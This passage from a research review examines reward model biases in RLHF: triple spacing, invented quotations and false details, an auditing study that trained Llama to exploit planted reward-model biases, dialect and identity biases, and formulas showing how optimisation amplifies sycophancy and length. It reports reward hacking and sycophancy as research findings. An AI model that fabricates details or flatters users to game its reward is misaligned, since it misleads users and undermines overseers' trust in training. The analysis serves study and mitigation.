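| Claim to learn continuously from interactions | The model's consciousness | 0.57 to 0.95 | 11% to 12% |
| Suggestion to see a mental health professional if distressed | Conspiracy theories | 2.46 to 3.20 | 17% to 26% |
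| Short explanations of terms in brackets | The model's consciousness | 1.47 to 2.16 | 26% to 39% |

The strangest result is triple spacing. The language model first generated the feature "minor spelling or typographical errors" from a single answer that contained a typo. Such errors lowered the reward model's score, and repeated words lowered it more. The next variation, extra spacing, raised the score, and the final one was triple spaces. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 1.0 to 1.3 points implies a probability of about 73% to 79% that a labeller would prefer the badly spaced answer.

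The effect of triple spaces depends heavily on the topic. In a further test, they raised the average score on 13 of the 20 topics, by up to 2.37 points for conspiracy theories. They lowered it on the other seven, including by 3.68 points for workplace emails. Averaged over the 20 topics, the effect is only about 0.07 points, so a test on mixed prompts could easily have missed it.

Following up on the invented quotations, Wang and colleagues wrote a broader feature of their own: adding specific, subtly false details about an event that never happened. These details raised the reward model's score by an average of 2.52 points, which corresponds to a probability of about 93% that the embellished answer is better. The judge preferred the embellished answers only 15.6% of the time. A policy trained with this reward model could gain a lot of reward by inventing details when it should admit that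 it can't find the event.

### How well the method works

A language model that edits an answer may change more than the intended feature, so the researchers used editing models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in the final tests and required the effect to hold for at least two of the three. Another language model gave more than 95% of the edits a 9 or 10 out of 10 for changing only what was necessary.

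The researchers also tested whether the search could find biases that they had planted. They raised the scores of answers that began with a word like "Sure", used section headers or contained lists, and then added random noise to the scores. The language model could still propose the right feature when the noise was much larger than the bonus. It did best when the feature was neither rare nor nearly universal among the answers. The success rates are rough because each setting had only ten runs, and the experiment tested only the step that proposes features, not the whole search.

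Five rounds of refinement also found more and stronger biases than a single large batch with the same total of 320 candidates. Wang and colleagues ran each version only once, so they treat this result as suggestive.

Length may explain some of the gains. Several of the printed examples start from a bare refusal such as "I can't help with that." Adding a quotation or a sentence about mental health makes the answer much longer, despite the instruction to keep the length about the same. Length is a weaker explanation for the gains from triple spaces, which add no words. It is also weaker for the false details, because the researchers told the editing models in that test to keep both the length and any refusal unchanged.

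The definition also depends on the judge's taste. Few people would defend triple spaces or invented quotations, but some might appreciate a suggestion to seek support if a conspiracy theory is causing distress. The researchers kept only the candidates they considered undesirable, though this adds their own judgment to Claude's. *RewardExplainer* (2026), a later method, uses human preferences instead. It keeps a candidate only if the reward model ranked the original pair differently from a human and a two-way counterfactual test confirms that the feature affects the score.

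The study covers one reward model, and the researchers point out that a policy might never learn some of these biases. None of the sampled answers contained triple spaces. If a policy never produces them during training, the reward model can't reward them, and the KL penalty discourages such unusual text. Invented quotations were also rare, appearing in 1.6% of answers. Mentioning goblins was a more practical exploit because the policy already used the word, so training could make it more common. Rarity offers less protection, however, when the policy can infer what the reward model favours.

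### A model trained to exploit a list of biases

In a 2025 Anthropic study on auditing language models for hidden objectives, Marks and co-authors examined that possibility by training a model to exploit a list of reward model biases, then asking teams of researchers to find what was wrong with it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training with Llama 3.3 70B, which is much larger than most of the models discussed so far, and released the result.

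Researchers first trained Llama on synthetic documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models. According to these documents, reward models favour recipes with chocolate, even when it is completely inappropriate, and mark down health advice that tells the user to see a doctor. Because the researchers planted these biases, the study is not evidence that any real reward model favours recipes with chocolate. They also did not train Llama against a reward model with these preferences.

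Instead, they scored each answer by the number of described biases it exploited, as judged by an AI classifier. For each prompt, they took four answers from a version of Llama instructed to maximise the reward model's score and two from the same version without those instructions. They paired the two highest-scoring answers with the two lowest-scoring ones and trained on these pairs with DPO.

The researchers left five of the biases described in the documents out of this second stage, and tried to remove every training example in which one of them was relevant. Training the model with DPO to exploit the other biases made it exploit these five more often too.

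The result depended on the training method. When the researchers used supervised fine-tuning on the high-scoring answers instead of DPO, the model exploited the practised biases more often but the held-out ones less often than before. They suspect their filter missed some examples where a held-out bias was relevant but the answer didn't exploit it. Supervised fine-tuning would teach the model to copy those answers, whereas DPO learns only from the difference between the two answers in a pair.

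The model had trained on descriptions of the held-out biases, so they were not entirely new to it. For a stricter test, the researchers gave the model several news articles, one of which said that reward models had a preference that had not appeared in training, such as a liking for bullet points. They then asked about a different article. In the control condition, the article attributed the preference to someone else, such as an academic reviewer or a mathematician. If the model had learned a general tendency to please reward models, it should have followed the preference more often when the article attributed it to reward models.

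For Llama, training increased this difference only slightly, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. For the original study's model, a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku, the difference grew by 11 percentage points over training. There is fairly good evidence that the exploitation spreads to biases that a model read about in training but did not practise exploiting. The evidence that it spreads to newly described biases is weaker and comes mainly from one model.

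The goblin habit required OpenAI's models only to repeat words that had earned reward. Anthropic's model also had a description of what reward models supposedly favour, and researchers deliberately trained it to use that description. The study therefore doesn't show that ordinary RLHF creates this tendency. If it did, fixing known biases one at a time would not be enough, because the policy could switch to another bias it had a description of, and published research on reward models could provide such descriptions.

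Planted biases can also show up in a model's predictions on unrelated text. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores a model assigns to each possible next word in ordinary web text before and after fine-tuning, then lists the words whose scores rose most consistently. On models with injected biases, a single pass found words related to roughly a third of the biases. A developer could run the same comparison on successive versions of a chatbot and might find a word like "goblin" before anyone notices it in conversation.

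## Demographic cues: dialect, stated identity and group opinion

Some of the words and patterns that change a reward model's score are demographic cues, which reveal something about a person, such as their dialect, race or gender. A user's prompt or the policy's answer may use a dialect or state someone's identity. The answer may also express an opinion that is more common in one group than in another.

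Whether a dialect appears in the prompt or the answer matters because the policy writes only the answer. If a reward model gives lower scores to answers in a dialect, a policy can gain reward by avoiding that dialect. If the reward model instead lowers the score of every answer to a prompt in that dialect by the same amount, the policy has no such incentive. Some results on dialect look contradictory mainly because studies differ in whether they put the dialect in the prompt or the answer.

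### Dialect in the answer

African American Language (AAL) is a variety of English that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak, with its own rules of grammar and pronunciation. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models handle it as well as mainstream American English. They took 1,843 non-programming prompts from RewardBench, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. They converted the prompts and answers to AAL with ten rules for grammar and ten for spellings that reflect pronunciation, then scored both versions with 17 reward models.

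On the mainstream texts, the reward models scored the preferred answer higher 70% to 89% of the time. When the prompt and both answers were in AAL, every reward model did worse. The average drop was 4 points and the largest was 7, and 12 of the 17 drops were statistically significant.

The reward models had become worse at telling a good answer from a bad one. A fixed penalty for dialect can't explain this, because it would apply to both answers and cancel out. One model correctly favoured a refusal when the user asked "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but favoured an answer that gave out a PIN when the user asked "What my partner iPhone PIN?" Mire and colleagues suggest that a lack of African American Language (AAL) in preference datasets is part of the cause.

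In a separate test, the researchers kept the prompt fixed and compared the mainstream English version of an answer with the African American Language (AAL) version. All 17 reward models favoured the mainstream version. The size of the preference (Cohen's d, the average difference in standard deviations) ranged from 0.39 to 0.96 when the prompt was in mainstream English and from 0.34 to 0.85 when it was in AAL. AAL prompts weakened the preference slightly in 13 of the 17 models but did not reverse it in any, as they would have if the models favoured replies in the user's own dialect. The researchers describe this as steering conversations towards mainstream English, though they measured only scores and did not train a policy.

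The direction of the preference is much less clear for human-written text. Mire and colleagues also scored 2,365 AAL texts, mostly tweets, each paired with a mainstream English equivalent written by a person. Six reward models significantly favoured mainstream English, nine significantly favoured AAL, and two showed no significant difference. Most of these effects were small.

The conversion rules may explain part of the contrast. AAL-speaking linguistics students rated the spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. In one answer, the conversion turned "upload" into "uploat", which a reward model could easily treat as a typo. Such errors could also account for some of the lost accuracy. The human-written test is limited too, because its tweets had no prompts and are quite unlike the answers that reward models normally score.

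A preference for mainstream replies is also not clearly a mistake. Mire and colleagues cite a study by Finch and co-authors (2025) in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. Users presumably differ in which they prefer. The loss of accuracy is more clearly a problem, since nobody benefits when a reward model picks the worse answer because of how the user speaks.

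### Dialect in the prompt

Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, varied only the prompt. The test used 1,200 reasoning questions, each in standard American English and in African American Vernacular English, another name for AAL. Ten reward models scored the same correct answer to both versions, and Elle calculated:

dialect gap = r(standard prompt, answer) − r(AAL prompt, answer)

A positive gap means that the answer scored higher when the question was in standard English.

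| Reward model | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen 8B | +0.48 |
| Ai2 Llama 8B, built on the base model | +0.41 |
| Skywork Qwen 4B | +0.32 |
| Ai2 Llama 70B | +0.03 |
| QRM Llama 8B | +0.01 |
| Skywork Llama 3B | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | −0.03 (not significant) |
| QRM Gemma 27B | −0.07 |
| Ai2 Llama 8B, built on the instruction-tuned model | −0.19 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | −0.22 |

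Eight of the ten gaps were statistically significant, but five favoured standard English and three favoured AAL. The direction also changed with the task. Averaged over the reward models, the gap was +0.43 for algorithms, −0.08 for logic and −0.14 for planning, with no significant gap for mathematics. All these effects were small (Cohen's d of at most 0.25).

Elle describes the change from +0.41 to −0.19 as a reversal after instruction tuning. The figures come from two separate reward models that Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI) built, one on the base version of Llama 8B and one on the instruction-tuned version. They suggest that the starting model affects the gap, but they are not evidence that a single reward model reversed its preference during training.

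These signs may be unstable because training does not determine how scores for one prompt compare with scores for another. Suppose a reward model gives a right answer 3.0 and a wrong one 1.0 when the question is in standard English, and 2.6 and 0.6 when it is in AAL. The dialect gap is +0.4, but the right answer scores two points higher than the wrong one in both dialects, so a policy would learn the same thing from both sets of scores.

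A gap in the score of one correct answer therefore doesn't show that a policy would treat AAL speakers differently. That would require the right answer's score margin over the wrong one to change with the dialect, and the accuracy that Mire and colleagues measured is closer to a test of this. The two studies are compatible, since a reward model can get worse at ranking answers to AAL prompts without scoring those answers lower on average. The gap would still matter if a developer filtered training data by score.

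Elle's tests of ordinary language models provide some evidence that the loss of accuracy is real. Questions in AAL lowered the models' accuracy by 3.09 points on average, compared with at most 1.23 points for random character errors or translation into another language. Developers usually build reward models from language models like these, so a reward model could inherit the difficulty with AAL.

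### Single words

An answer can also contain a word that refers to a group. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma.

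Two reward models ranked some words for groups of people among their lowest-scoring tokens. In a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, "LOVE" scored 4.56 and "blacks" scored −9.25, close to "killers" at −9.31. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, "freedom" scored highest, at 3.36, and "homosexuals" scored −11.31, lower than every token except a fragment of computer code. "Blacks" and "homosexuals" were each about 2.8 standard deviations below the average token.

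Neither word would be a sensible answer to the question, and "pathologist" got the same score as "blacks". The plural nouns are also dated and often appear in hostile text, so their form could partly explain the low scores. Comparing them with matched words such as "whites" and "heterosexuals" would be a fairer test. But the problem doesn't seem limited to those word forms, since Christian and colleagues also report low scores for "Black people" and "Jews".

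The researchers suspect that harmlessness training is the cause. If words for minority groups appear mostly in offensive answers that labellers reject, a reward model can learn to lower the score for the word itself. Hate-speech detectors make a similar mistake when they flag harmless sentences that contain "Muslim" or "mosque". A policy could then raise its score by leaving out a word, which is the reverse of the concept exploit. This explanation is untested. The pretrained model also contributes, since common words tended to score higher even after the researchers accounted for how positive they were, and training on preference labels shouldn't make a reward model favour common words.

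Elle applied the same method to dialect, comparing tokens that appear only in dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", with tokens that appear only in the standard versions, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". The dialect tokens scored an average of 0.55 points higher across five dialects, and 0.50 points higher for AAL alone. Reward models therefore don't seem to subtract a fixed amount for each dialect word.

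But the tokens in the two lists don't match in meaning. "Calculate" is an especially poor answer, in any dialect, to a question about the greatest thing ever. Christian and colleagues found that positive words score higher on this prompt, so a difference in emotional tone between the lists could produce the same result. Scores for isolated tokens also poorly predict how a reward model scores whole answers.

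### A stated identity

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, added a short statement such as "I am a woman." to the start of an answer. They trained a reward model, based on Llama 2 7B, on answers from a Reddit legal advice forum, using upvotes as the preference labels. They then had it compare two copies of the same answer with different openings. An unbiased model would prefer each copy about half the time.

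| Opening | Compared with | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| "I am a woman." | No statement | 98.8% |
| "I am a man." | No statement | 93.0% |
| "I am a woman." | "I am a man." | 90.5% |
| "I am black." | No statement | 99.4% |
| "I am white." | No statement | 90.6% |
| "I am black." | "I am white." | 79.4% |

The preferences were most extreme when an answer that stated an identity was compared with one that didn't. But every identity won these comparisons easily, so the reward model may have favoured any answer that opens with a personal remark. Comparisons between two identities are better evidence of demographic bias. The 90.5% preference for "woman" over "man" is still very strong, since the answers were otherwise identical.

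The statement could also override the quality of the answer. The reward model normally agreed with the labels 79% of the time. Agreement fell to 61% when only the worse answer opened with "I am a woman" and rose to 88% when only the better answer did.

Which identities the reward models favoured depended on their training data. Those trained on Reddit data consistently favoured "woman" over "man", and usually "black" over "white". Those trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data tended to favour answers with no gender statement, and "white" over "black". Language models wrote the answers in the Anthropic data, and Kumar and colleagues suggest that a claim to be human looked out of place there.

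The researchers also tested the underlying language models before any preference training. Each had its own pattern of preferences, but these converged once the researchers trained the models on the Reddit data. This is good evidence that the bias came mainly from the preference data, but it doesn't show how. Reddit users may have upvoted answers from women, or the reward models may have picked up some other pattern that the statement triggered.

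To correct the bias, the researchers made three extra copies of each training pair, put randomly chosen statements before the answers and kept the original label. The statements therefore no longer predicted which answer was better. After this training, statements affected accuracy much less, and the preference between "woman" and "man" almost disappeared, with little loss of ordinary accuracy. Training with statements about race also reduced the effect of statements about gender, though less than training with statements about gender did.

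The repaired model still clearly preferred answers with no identity statement. Kumar and colleagues take this as a sign that it can ignore irrelevant information, but a model that ignored the statement would have no preference either way. The preference may instead be a mild overcorrection, which would matter where identity is relevant, for example when someone asks women about their experience of a medical procedure.

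The setup differs from ordinary RLHF in two ways. The reward model received both answers together and compared them, whereas most reward models score one answer at a time. The identity statements are also artificial, as the researchers acknowledge, because a chatbot has little reason to begin legal advice with "I am a woman."

### Opinions typical of a group

An answer can suggest a demographic group without naming it, by taking a position that the group tends to hold. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared the scores of seven reward models with people's answers to survey questions. The main source was OpinionQA, which contains 493 multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls and the answers of 60 demographic groups.

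For each question, Elle scored every option and converted the scores to percentages with the same exponential formula as in the Bradley–Terry model. If two options score 1 and 0, they get 73% and 27%. Elle then measured how closely these percentages matched a group's answers:

alignment = average over questions of (1 − distance / largest possible distance)

The distance is the amount of probability that has to move, multiplied by the number of steps it moves along the ordered options. In this example, if half the group chose each option, the distance is 0.23 and the alignment is 0.77.

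Alignment varied more between reward models than between groups. On PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with language models, alignment with all respondents together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across reward models. But the seven reward models ranked the groups in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on OpinionQA. They aligned most closely with people from the American South with less formal education. People with more extreme political views and members of some religious groups ranked lower.

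The method makes these results hard to interpret. If the two options scored 0.1 and 0 instead of 1 and 0, the reward model would rank them in the same order, but alignment with the evenly divided group would rise from 0.77 to about 0.98. A reward model that barely distinguishes the options will therefore appear aligned with any group whose members disagree. This might explain why people with extreme views, who probably agree with each other more, ranked lower. The similar ranking of groups across models may partly reflect how divided each group is, rather than whose opinions the reward models score higher.

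Elle also tested for stereotypes using questions with labelled options, which avoids this problem. In one example, a Christian and a Muslim both flee a bombing, and the question is who planted the bomb. Without further evidence, the right answer is "unknown". The reward models had no common pattern. One never chose "unknown", and another chose it far too often. On a second set of questions, two models favoured stereotypes and three showed little preference among the options, even when some were irrelevant.

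Elle then tried to shift the scores towards a chosen group by describing the person in the prompt, instructing the model to answer as a member of the group, or adding a survey question with the person's reply. The effect sizes were only 0.06 to 0.15, and in most cases alignment was better without the extra text. On the stereotype questions, the extra text made some reward models worse.

One plausible reason is that ordinary preference data rarely contains pairs where the better answer depends on who is asking, so the reward model has little chance to learn how a description of the user should change the score. Reward models can respond to other text in the prompt. Sharma and colleagues made the Claude 2 reward model choose less sycophantic answers by adding a request for the truth, and a user's guess changed the choices of every reward model that Fein and colleagues tested. Predicting a group's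 opinions on hundreds of political and social questions is harder, and Elle's reward models were older and mostly small.

### Groups that ask about different things

All the tests described so far give every group the same questions. Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, object that people from different groups often ask about different things, so a reward model could pass these tests and still serve some groups worse. They consider a reward model fair if its average score is about the same for every group when the answers are equally good.

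They defined eight groups by academic discipline, including physics, economics and computer science, and collected 2,000 abstracts for each from an online archive of research papers. Each prompt asked for an abstract for a paper with a given title, and the answer was the real abstract. For all eight reward models, the average score differed significantly across disciplines. In each model, at least 23 of the 28 pairs of disciplines differed significantly.

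The study doesn't hold content fixed. A physics abstract differs from an economics abstract in topic, vocabulary, style and perhaps length, and any of these could change the score. Song and colleagues assume that expert-written abstracts are equally good in every field, but even if they are, the average scores come from different prompts and may not be comparable. The study shows that scores vary with the subject, but it provides little evidence of bias against economists or physicists as people.

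The researchers also conclude that better reward models are fairer, because two of the highest-ranked models had the smallest gaps between disciplines. They calculated each gap as a percentage of the model's average score, which is unreliable when the zero point is arbitrary. If two disciplines average 2 and 3, the gap is 40% of the overall average. Adding ten points to every score changes no ranking but reduces the gap to 8%. Their percentages range from about 10% to 263%, except for one of −112%, which is negative because that model's average score was negative.

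### When a demographic bias is an exploit

None of the six studies trained a policy against a biased reward model or used one for best-of-N sampling, so they don't document reward hacking in the strict sense, where a policy raises its score by exploiting the bias. The table shows whether a policy could do so by changing its answers.

| Study | Where the cue is | How a policy could gain |
|---|---|---|
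| Mire and colleagues | Wording of the answer | Write in mainstream English |
| Kumar and colleagues | Statement at the start of the answer | Claim a favoured identity |
| Christian and colleagues | Word in the answer | Avoid naming certain groups |
| Elle on opinions | Position the answer takes | Give the favoured opinion |
| Elle on dialect | Wording of the prompt | No gain from the measured gap |
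| Song and colleagues | Subject of the prompt | No gain from the measured gap |

Five of the 17 models in Mire and colleagues are language models trained with DPO, and they provide the closest thing to evidence about a trained policy. Their "reward" is the logarithm of how much more probable an answer became relative to a reference model, so a higher score for mainstream English means that mainstream answers gained probability relative to AAL ones. Training shifted all five models towards mainstream English on the converted texts, but on the human-written texts it shifted four towards AAL and only Qwen1.5-7B-Chat towards mainstream English.

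There is still a good case for counting the biases in the first four rows as exploits, because a dialect or an identity can affect the score without making the answer better, just as length can. Penalizing one kind of answer also favors the alternative. Best-of-N would act on the bias without any training. If two drafts were equally good and only one opened with "I am a woman.", Kumar and colleagues' reward model would almost always pick the draft with that opening. Fein and colleagues treat demographic bias as a reward model fault alongside length and sycophancy, and test for it with Discrim-eval, a set of decisions about hypothetical people.

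How much these biases would change a policy depends on what the policy already writes. Most chatbots answer in mainstream English by default and rarely claim a gender, so a policy would gain little reward by exploiting those biases. Avoiding the names of groups is a more realistic exploit, because a policy can do it in ordinary answers and readers may not notice.

The loss of accuracy on AAL means that the policy learns from a reward model that makes more mistakes for some users, not that it exploits a preference for a feature. This could harm those users even if nothing in the answer reveals a demographic group. The problem would barely change an overall benchmark score. If 5% of prompts were in AAL and accuracy on them fell by 4 points, average accuracy would fall by only 0.2 points.

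## How a small tilt in the labels becomes a large change in the model

Labellers in the WebGPT dataset picked the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, but PPO more than doubled the average length of the policy's answers. A slight preference in the labels can grow in two steps. First, the reward model can rely on a feature more heavily than people do. The policy can then produce far more of that feature than the size of the reward would suggest. Both steps can also occur with agreement, creature words and demographic cues.

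### Five features in the same reward models

Most studies measure one bias at a time, on different models and data, so their figures are hard to compare. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five features on the same four reward models: length, structure (mostly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, which means covering many points without detail on any. The models have 2 to 27 billion parameters, and their developers trained them all on Skywork's public collection of preference pairs.

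For each feature, the researchers took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to each one to strengthen the feature, then rewrite the result to weaken it. The test compared these two rewrites, so both answers had been edited by GPT-4o. Three people also judged each pair, and the majority view counted as the human preference. For vagueness, the three judges were the researchers, because the questions needed specialist knowledge.

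On average, the reward models favoured the version with more of the feature in over 60% of pairs, and they disagreed with the human majority in 39.4%. The results varied widely by feature. The reward models favoured the longer answer 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the answer with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9%. They favoured lists in 89.5% of pairs, about as often as people did, and chose the sycophantic version slightly less often than people did. But three commercial language models acting as judges chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people were evenly split.

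Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated each feature's correlation with preferences on these pairs. The average was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model, so people slightly disliked the features overall, while the reward model clearly tended to choose responses that had them.

The researchers suggest that reward models amplify subtle patterns in their training data. They checked 2,500 of the training pairs and found that when only one answer was structured, labellers had picked it 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%, but the reward models' preference for jargon was lower, at 47.5%. The larger gap is between the training labels and what people chose when jargon was almost the only difference. In ordinary data, an answer with technical terms may also be more expert, and a reward model can learn to reward the terms instead of the expertise. The study is good evidence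 of this confusion, but weaker evidence that the reward models exaggerated the preference in their labels.

### A few hundred pairs can change a reward model

Bharadwaj and colleagues used counterfactual data augmentation to correct the biases. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original label. They then trained each reward model further on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature. For the structure and jargon features, they also added some ordinary pairs.

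The reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between their preference rates and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Their scores on RewardBench barely changed. The table shows the change for each feature in percentage points.

| Feature | Change in preference for the feature | Change in disagreement with people | 95% interval for disagreement |
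|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance. The researchers attribute the increases for sycophancy and structure to overcorrection, since the reward models had not favoured either feature more than people did. Overcorrection is likely with this design because the added feature always appears in the rejected answer, so the reward model learns to mark it down whether or not it was overvalued before. Kumar and colleagues avoided this in their work on identity statements by placing the statements at random.

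A similarly small number of pairs can introduce a bias. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) removed all examples with bold text or lists from a preference dataset, then added a few pairs in which the preferred answer had the formatting and the rejected answer was the same text without it. The reward model favoured bold text in 57.5% of test comparisons with no added pairs, 66% with 0.35% added, and 88% with 0.7% added (at most about 500 pairs). For lists, adding 0.7% raised the rate from 51% to 77.5%.

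These few pairs probably have such a large effect because only the formatting can explain their labels. In ordinary pairs, many features differ at once and pull the reward model in different directions.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the bias carried over to the policy. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on its own answers, using the reward models to choose the best and worst of five answers to each prompt. Llama already used bold text and lists often, and training with the biased reward models made both more common, as did training with the reward model trained without planted pairs.

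A bigger dataset averages out independent errors in the labels, but not a shift that pushes many labels the same way. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stress among annotators could cause such a shift, but has no data showing that it does.

### Shortcuts that training accuracy can hide

A reward model can also memorise exceptions to a shortcut, which makes the shortcut look less harmful than it is. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured this with counterfactual memorisation:

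memorisation of a pair = average P(correct choice) when the pair is in the training data − average P(correct choice) when it is not

For each dataset, the researchers trained 25 copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama reward model, each on a different subset. Each pair of answers was in 20 subsets and missing from five, so they could give it a value by comparing the models trained on it with those that weren't. A high value means that the reward model gets the pair right mainly because it was trained on that pair. The researchers then trained a small network to predict these values from features of the two answers and information about the users.

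The study used PRISM and the English part of Community Alignment. In PRISM, 21 language models wrote the answers, and which model wrote an answer was one of the strongest predictors. The reward models had learned to favour the style of generally popular models. They did much worse on unseen pairs where the user had preferred an answer from an unpopular model, but they got more of these pairs right after training on them.

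In Community Alignment, one model wrote all four answers to a prompt, so this shortcut was not available. The reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from users with no more than secondary education. Almost all these users had joined in a second recruitment wave, meant to include more people with less education. They did not differ from the others in their English or the topics they discussed. The researchers conclude that the reward models memorised a trait of this group. A simpler possibility is that these users had somewhat different preferences, which labels from everyone else could not predict. Either way, a reward model trained without such users would predict their preferences poorly.

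In both datasets, the reward models tended to favour longer, more complex answers on unseen pairs, and compliance over refusal. They memorised many of the exceptions in the training pairs, such as cases where the user had preferred a very brief answer. In RLHF, the policy generates new answers, so a reward model that has memorised these exceptions will still apply its general preference for length or compliance.

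Most signs of sycophancy, by contrast, had little effect on these reward models. On unseen pairs, the models did worse when only the preferred answer adopted the user's framing without question, which suggests that they did not generally favour such answers.

Verhoeven and colleagues also found that the reward models memorised pairs with a strong user preference more than close calls, which they consider a waste of capacity. This fits Singhal and colleagues' finding that reward models learned mostly from easy pairs. For PRISM, though, the training objective included the strength of the preference, which may have directly encouraged this memorisation. All these results are associations and do not establish what caused the memorisation. The reward model was also small, although a reduced version of the experiment with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

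### How a bonus changes the odds

The second step can turn a small preference into a large one even if the reward model reproduces the labels perfectly. The reason is in the usual RLHF objective. For a single prompt, it is:

Σ π(y) · [r(y) − β · log(π(y) / π₀(y))]

The sum runs over all possible answers y. Now define a new policy π* by multiplying each answer's starting probability by a factor that depends on its score:

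π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β · log(π*(y) / π₀(y)) + β · log Z. Substituting this into the objective leaves:

β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so the best policy is π*.

Suppose two answers are alike except that one agrees with the user and scores b points higher for it. In the ratio of their probabilities under π*, Z and the shared part of the score cancel, and the starting ratio is multiplied by exp(b / β). If every agreeing answer gets the same bonus and scores are otherwise distributed alike, this holds for the whole group:

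odds of agreement after training = odds before × exp(b / β)

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a bonus of 0.5 for agreement means that labellers would choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time if the two answers were otherwise equal. The table shows how often the policy would agree after training with this bonus, depending on how often it agreed before.

| β | Factor for the odds | Starting at 30% | Starting at 1% |
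|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 41% | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 54% | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 98% | 60% |

When β is 1, the factor equals the labellers' own odds of 62 to 38. When β is 0.1, it is those odds raised to the tenth power. With a weak KL penalty, optimisation therefore turns a mild preference in the labels into a model that agrees almost every time.

Developers often use values this low. Zhang and colleagues used 0.1 for DPO and started PPO at 0.01, and Singhal and colleagues normally used 0.04 for PPO. These runs don't reach the theoretical optimum, because developers stop training much earlier and the network can't adjust every answer's probability separately. The table therefore shows the direction and possible size of the effect, but doesn't predict the result of a particular run. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the scores, since multiplying every score by ten is equivalent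 to dividing β by ten.

The same formula applies to length, which varies by degree. Suppose the lengths of the starting policy's answers are normally distributed, with a mean of 100 tokens and a standard deviation of 40. Suppose also that each extra token adds 0.005 points to the reward, an amount that would be almost impossible to notice in a single comparison. The optimal policy's average length is then higher by 0.005 × 40² / β. If β is 0.1, the average rises by 80 tokens, to 180.

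Repeated training can have a similar effect. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* considers a developer who replaces the frozen starting model with the newly trained policy and trains again. If each round reaches its optimum, k rounds are equivalent to one round with β divided by k. With a bonus of 0.5 and β at 0.5, the share of agreeing answers would rise from 30% to 54% after one round, then to 76%, 90%, 96% and 98% over the next four. In the paper's experiments, resetting the starting model and lowering β produced matching reward model scores, but resetting gave better true performance. The goblin feedback loop may have worked partly in this way, since each new model started from data that already contained more goblins.

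Best-of-N has no KL penalty, but N limits how far it can go. In the extreme case, any agreeing answer outranks every answer that disagrees. The selected answer then disagrees only if all N answers do:

P(selected answer agrees) = 1 − 0.7^N

If 30% of answers agree with the user, the chance that at least one of N sampled answers agrees is 51% for N = 2, 76% for N = 4 and 94% for N = 8. A small bonus for agreement is enough to make an agreeing answer win if the answers are otherwise almost tied. If their scores differ widely for other reasons, the same bonus will rarely change which answer wins.

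### When optimisation reduces an exploit

Agreeing answers usually differ from corrections in more than their agreement, so their scores differ for other reasons too. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a general result that takes this into account. Let g be 1 if an answer has a feature and 0 if it does not. Then the change in how often the feature appears is exactly:

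share after − share before = Cov(g, exp(r / β)) / Z

Cov is the covariance over the starting policy's answers, which is positive if answers with the feature tend to have higher values of exp(r / β). (The paper uses β for the inverse of the penalty weight, so its formulas have βr in place of r / β.) When optimisation is weak, the change is approximately:

Cov(g, r) / β = p(1 − p) · (average score with the feature − average score without it) / β

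Here p is the share of the starting policy's responses that show the feature. The feature therefore becomes more common at first if its covariance with reward under that policy is positive, and less common if it is negative. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero if the policy almost never or almost always shows the feature, so a chatbot that never mentions its gender would be slow to learn to claim one.

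This condition differs from a test with counterfactual pairs because the covariance includes everything that tends to come with the feature. That may explain why lists became more common when Zhang and colleagues trained a policy with the reward model that had no planted pairs. That reward model showed almost no bias toward lists themselves, at 51%, but answers with lists may have scored higher for other reasons.

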